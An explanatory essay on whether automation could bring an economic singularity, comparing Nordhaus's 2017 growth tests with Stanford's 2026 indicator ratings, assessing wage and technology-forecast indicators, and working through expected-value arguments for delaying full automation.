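In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that such a change was already under way. In an economic "singularity", improvements in computing make growth speed up without limit. Nordhaus counts it as having arrived once growth passes 20% a year, and he accepts that it would differ from earlier automation.

In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on how easily producers can replace labour and other inputs with computing. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, computing eventually becomes so cheap that further improvements hardly matter, and growth depends on whatever is still scarce. If it is above 1, computing takes over a growing share of production and growth accelerates. Nordhaus simulated the second case with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, and growth became explosive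 after about 70 years.

Almost all income in this simulation went to the owners of capital, yet wages grew faster and faster. Machines never became perfect substitutes for workers, so workers still received a tiny share of an enormous output. When Nordhaus assumed that machines could fully replace unskilled workers, those workers' wages fell along with the price of machines, much as nineteenth-century experts at adding columns of figures lost their value to mechanical calculators.

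He first examined consumer spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1% a year. An approaching singularity would instead raise their share and speed up growth.

He then proposed six tests based on production. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* kept three of them and added other measures. The table compares his results with the lab's ratings of 1 July 2026:

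| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, about 1 | Dropped as hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but reaches 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped because the ratio could eventually fall |
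| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild on two measures, strong on a third |
| Official figures miss fast productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now as hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is "not near". The Stanford lab sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation so far. It rates two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The mild ones include real interest rates, which the lab rated as neutral in an earlier edition, and electricity generation.

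Even the strong ratings don't show a break. The lab rates an indicator as strong if it is higher than about 95% of the values expected had the series stayed at its 2010 level, so a series that keeps rising along its old trend can qualify. According to the lab, both strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends. If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the twelve indicators would probably still have reached at least the mild level by chance.

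Nordhaus's dates have a different weakness, which is that he gets them by extending current trends at a steady pace, although his own theory predicts that growth will accelerate. The reliability of this kind of extrapolation is in dispute. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, one participant objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. Another thought that, based on economic arguments of this sort, the chance of a singularity by 2100 was below 50%, but that there was still a meaningful chance of one soon.

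### What to watch

The tests are mainly about growth, so they can't show whether people's wages will keep up. Three other indicators are closer to that question:

| Indicator | If the old pattern continues | If it breaks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income | Stable or falling slowly | Falls fast and keeps falling | Wages can rise while it falls |
| Wages compared with productivity | Both rise over a decade or two | Productivity rises while total pay stagnates or falls | May give no warning before a collapse |
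| New tasks for people | Appear about as fast as machines take over old ones | Appear more slowly, or machines do them from the start | Nobody measures it directly |

The labour share is the easiest to find but the hardest to interpret, because in the earlier worked example it was already falling while wages were still rising. It is also hard to measure, because official figures for capital's share include the value machines lose as they age, the earnings of the self-employed and, for the whole economy, the value homeowners get from their houses.

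Comparing wages with productivity is more useful, as long as the forecaster counts total pay per adult, since average pay per job can rise when the worst-paid jobs disappear. Productivity figures can also mislead. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported one AI expert's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025. But The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that tighter immigration had removed many workers from low-productivity industries, which raises the average without making anyone more productive. It also cites an estimate that about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025 came from spending on data centres and related investment.

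A shortage of new tasks would probably be the earliest warning, because displaced workers would run short of work to move into before wages came under general pressure. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the number of new tasks indirectly, and new job titles enter the census index only after enough people report them. A better measure would be how long people keep doing a new task before a machine can do it for less money. If that time fell from thirty years to two, displaced workers would have much less work to move into, even if new job titles kept appearing at the usual rate.

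None of these indicators measures living standards after taxes and benefits, and none would reveal a loss of human control.

### How technology forecasts have scored

A forecaster also needs to know how far to trust long-range predictions of technology, including the ones behind *p*. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored past forecasts and examined nine features that might explain their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, which include extending trends, were more accurate than qualitative ones such as expert opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives a similar account of an analysis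 with defence origins. This is probably the same research, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

Trend forecasting has worked especially well in computing. Nordhaus reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 performed 93 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and speeds had been growing by 82% a year. Extending that trend would have predicted 10¹⁸ operations a second by about 2020. The first machine on the official ranking to reach that speed did so in 2022, about two years later than predicted.

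But people tend to make quantitative forecasts about things that are easy to measure, such as the speed of a computer, and these may also be easier to predict. Informed judgment can do better than a trend when conditions change. In one RAND Forecasting Initiative example, a projection from past data put trade between the United States and China in 2020 at $635 billion, while a crowd of forecasters predicted $510 billion. The actual figure was $560 billion, closer to the crowd's forecast, though the crowd overestimated the drop below the trend.

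Some expert forecasts have apparently done well too. In 2015, 24x7 reported that ECRI, an American institute that evaluates medical technology, had found that 75% of its early predictions about major technologies were still sound once hospitals and doctors were routinely using those technologies. But ECRI was judging its own work, and the technologies were already in development when it made the predictions.

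Trends are therefore a reasonable starting point for forecasting what machines will be able to do and what they will cost, which helps with *p*. They are much less useful for *b*. A forecaster could predict the price of a robot to the dollar and still be wrong about whether people who lose their jobs to it will have another source of income.

### When the stakes justify waiting

The decision to go ahead with full automation depends on how easily any harm could be repaired, as well as how likely it is. Someone may want to wait because of an unlikely harm that would be permanent, yet accept a likely one that would be easy to repair.

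Suppose a society could automate everything now. If it goes well, people gain 100 units of well-being, and if it goes badly, they permanently lose 300. With a 30% chance of harm, going ahead has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so never automating would be better. But suppose waiting ten years would reduce the gain to 90 units and reveal whether full automation would be harmful. The society could then go ahead only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 = 63. If people could quickly undo a bad outcome, so that they lost only 20 units, going ahead now would have an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, slightly more than waiting.

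Waiting helps only if people learn more about the danger in the meantime. Otherwise, it just postpones the same risk. With a permanent loss of 300, the ten-year wait is worthwhile only if it would reveal at least 30% of the bad cases. Nordhaus expects that labour's loss of importance "will flash warning signals", leaving people time to decide how to live with it. That is plausible if the change is slow and the signals are clear, but economists in the 1990s took about four years to recognize even a welcome change in productivity.

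Some harms are easier to undo than others. A government that still answers to its people can respond to falling wages by taxing the owners of machines and paying everyone an income. But if people lose control of the government or the machines, they may have no way to regain it. A 10% chance of harm is therefore a stronger reason to delay giving machines power over people than to delay using them in factories.

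Delay also harms people. If full automation raised growth in average income from 2% to 10% a year, a ten-year delay would leave average income at less than half of what it could have been. Some people would die of diseases that the new machines might have helped to cure. Delaying partial automation does harm too, since Waymo's cars appear to have avoided serious crashes.

Acting too early on an optimistic forecast is also risky. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that the US Congressional Budget Office added an expected productivity gain from AI to its main forecast in February 2026. If the gain doesn't arrive, tax revenue will fall short, and policies that slow growth, such as restrictions on immigration, will cost more than the government expected.

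Governments can allow automation in some areas before others. They can let robots build houses and drive taxis while keeping people in charge of courts, police and armies, where a mistake would be hardest to reverse. This gives up some of the benefits, but far fewer than delaying all automation would.
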